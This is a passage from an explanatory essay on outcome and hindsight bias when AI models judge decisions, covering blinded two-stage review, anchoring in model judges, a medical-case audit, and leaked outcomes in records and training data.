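The outage raises the estimated risk from 2% to 3.9%, and the expected cost of updating at once from $4,000 to $7,800. That is still well below $20,000, so on these figures the next engineer should make the same choice.

The warning is a legitimate reason to lower the rating, because it changes what the engineer could have known. But a reviewer who knows about the outage may give the warning too much weight. The company can check by adding the warning to the first file and giving the file to another fresh copy of the model. If that copy still rates the decision as reasonable, the lower rating was probably due more to knowing about the outage than to the warning.

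A second reviewer should also work without seeing the first one's verdict. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes prior scores as a known problem for model judges, and tested them with earlier scores unrelated to the quality of the work. The company could also compare the ratings from the two stages over many incidents. If the ratings regularly fall after bad results and rise after good ones, and no new record explains the change, its reviewers have outcome bias.

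### Why some reviewers keep the result

A blinded reviewer, who doesn't know what went wrong, may overlook a danger in the file. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) therefore chose a compromise in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*. They replayed 300 medical cases in steps and had AI systems decide on tests and treatment at each step, using only the evidence available by then. If it was unclear when a piece of evidence had become available, they released it at the latest plausible time. The systems never saw the doctors' own assessments or plans.

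The model judge that rated these decisions also had no later evidence, but it had the patient's final diagnosis. Its prompt included four rules against hindsight. Two of them were to accept any medically defensible alternative and not to penalise a system for missing the diagnosis before the evidence supported it.

The audit found risks that a check of final answers would have missed. In the cases from a Chinese teaching hospital, 55.2% of the runs that ended in an acceptable diagnosis included at least one decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm. That figure is calibrated to ratings by clinicians who also knew the diagnosis, so hindsight could have raised it. The four rules are instructions, and instructions often fail to make a model judge as if it didn't know something. A two-stage review would avoid this problem, since the judge could rate each decision before seeing the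 diagnosis, then use the diagnosis to look for missed dangers.

### Clues, memories and real evidence

A file can reveal the result even after someone has removed every mention of it. Zhu and colleagues studied hospital records in which a model had written summaries meant to describe patients before they reached hospital. A filter rejected about a third of the summaries for stating the diagnosis. Four models still identified the right diagnosis from 39.7% of the remaining summaries, compared with 25.4% when they read records from the patient's arrival. Hindsight may not account for the whole gap. Building the file from records made at the time is therefore safer than asking a model to clean up a finished report, as self-blinding would require.

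Reviewers can also guess how a case ended if the company reviews only failures. Mixing in decisions that turned out well would make the guess less reliable.

A fresh copy of a model hasn't seen the conversation, but it still has what it learned in training. Liu, Wei and colleagues found in *ExAnte* that models often rely on later knowledge in tasks such as predicting share prices, even when given an explicit cutoff date. A copy asked about a famous bankruptcy may therefore know the outcome, however carefully someone prepares the file. In such cases, the first stage needs a model whose training ended before the event, or a person who doesn't know the case. Changing the names might help with an obscure case, but a model can still recognize a well-known one from its distinctive facts.

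A judgment made before seeing the result may need revising afterwards, because the result is fair evidence when the file has little detail. The reviewer in the database case had a detailed file with stated odds, so the outage added little. If the file had held only a one-line note saying "update installed", the same outage would have been a good reason to suspect carelessness and look for more records. Hiding the result also can't help explain why payments failed, because an investigator has to know about a failure to trace its cause.
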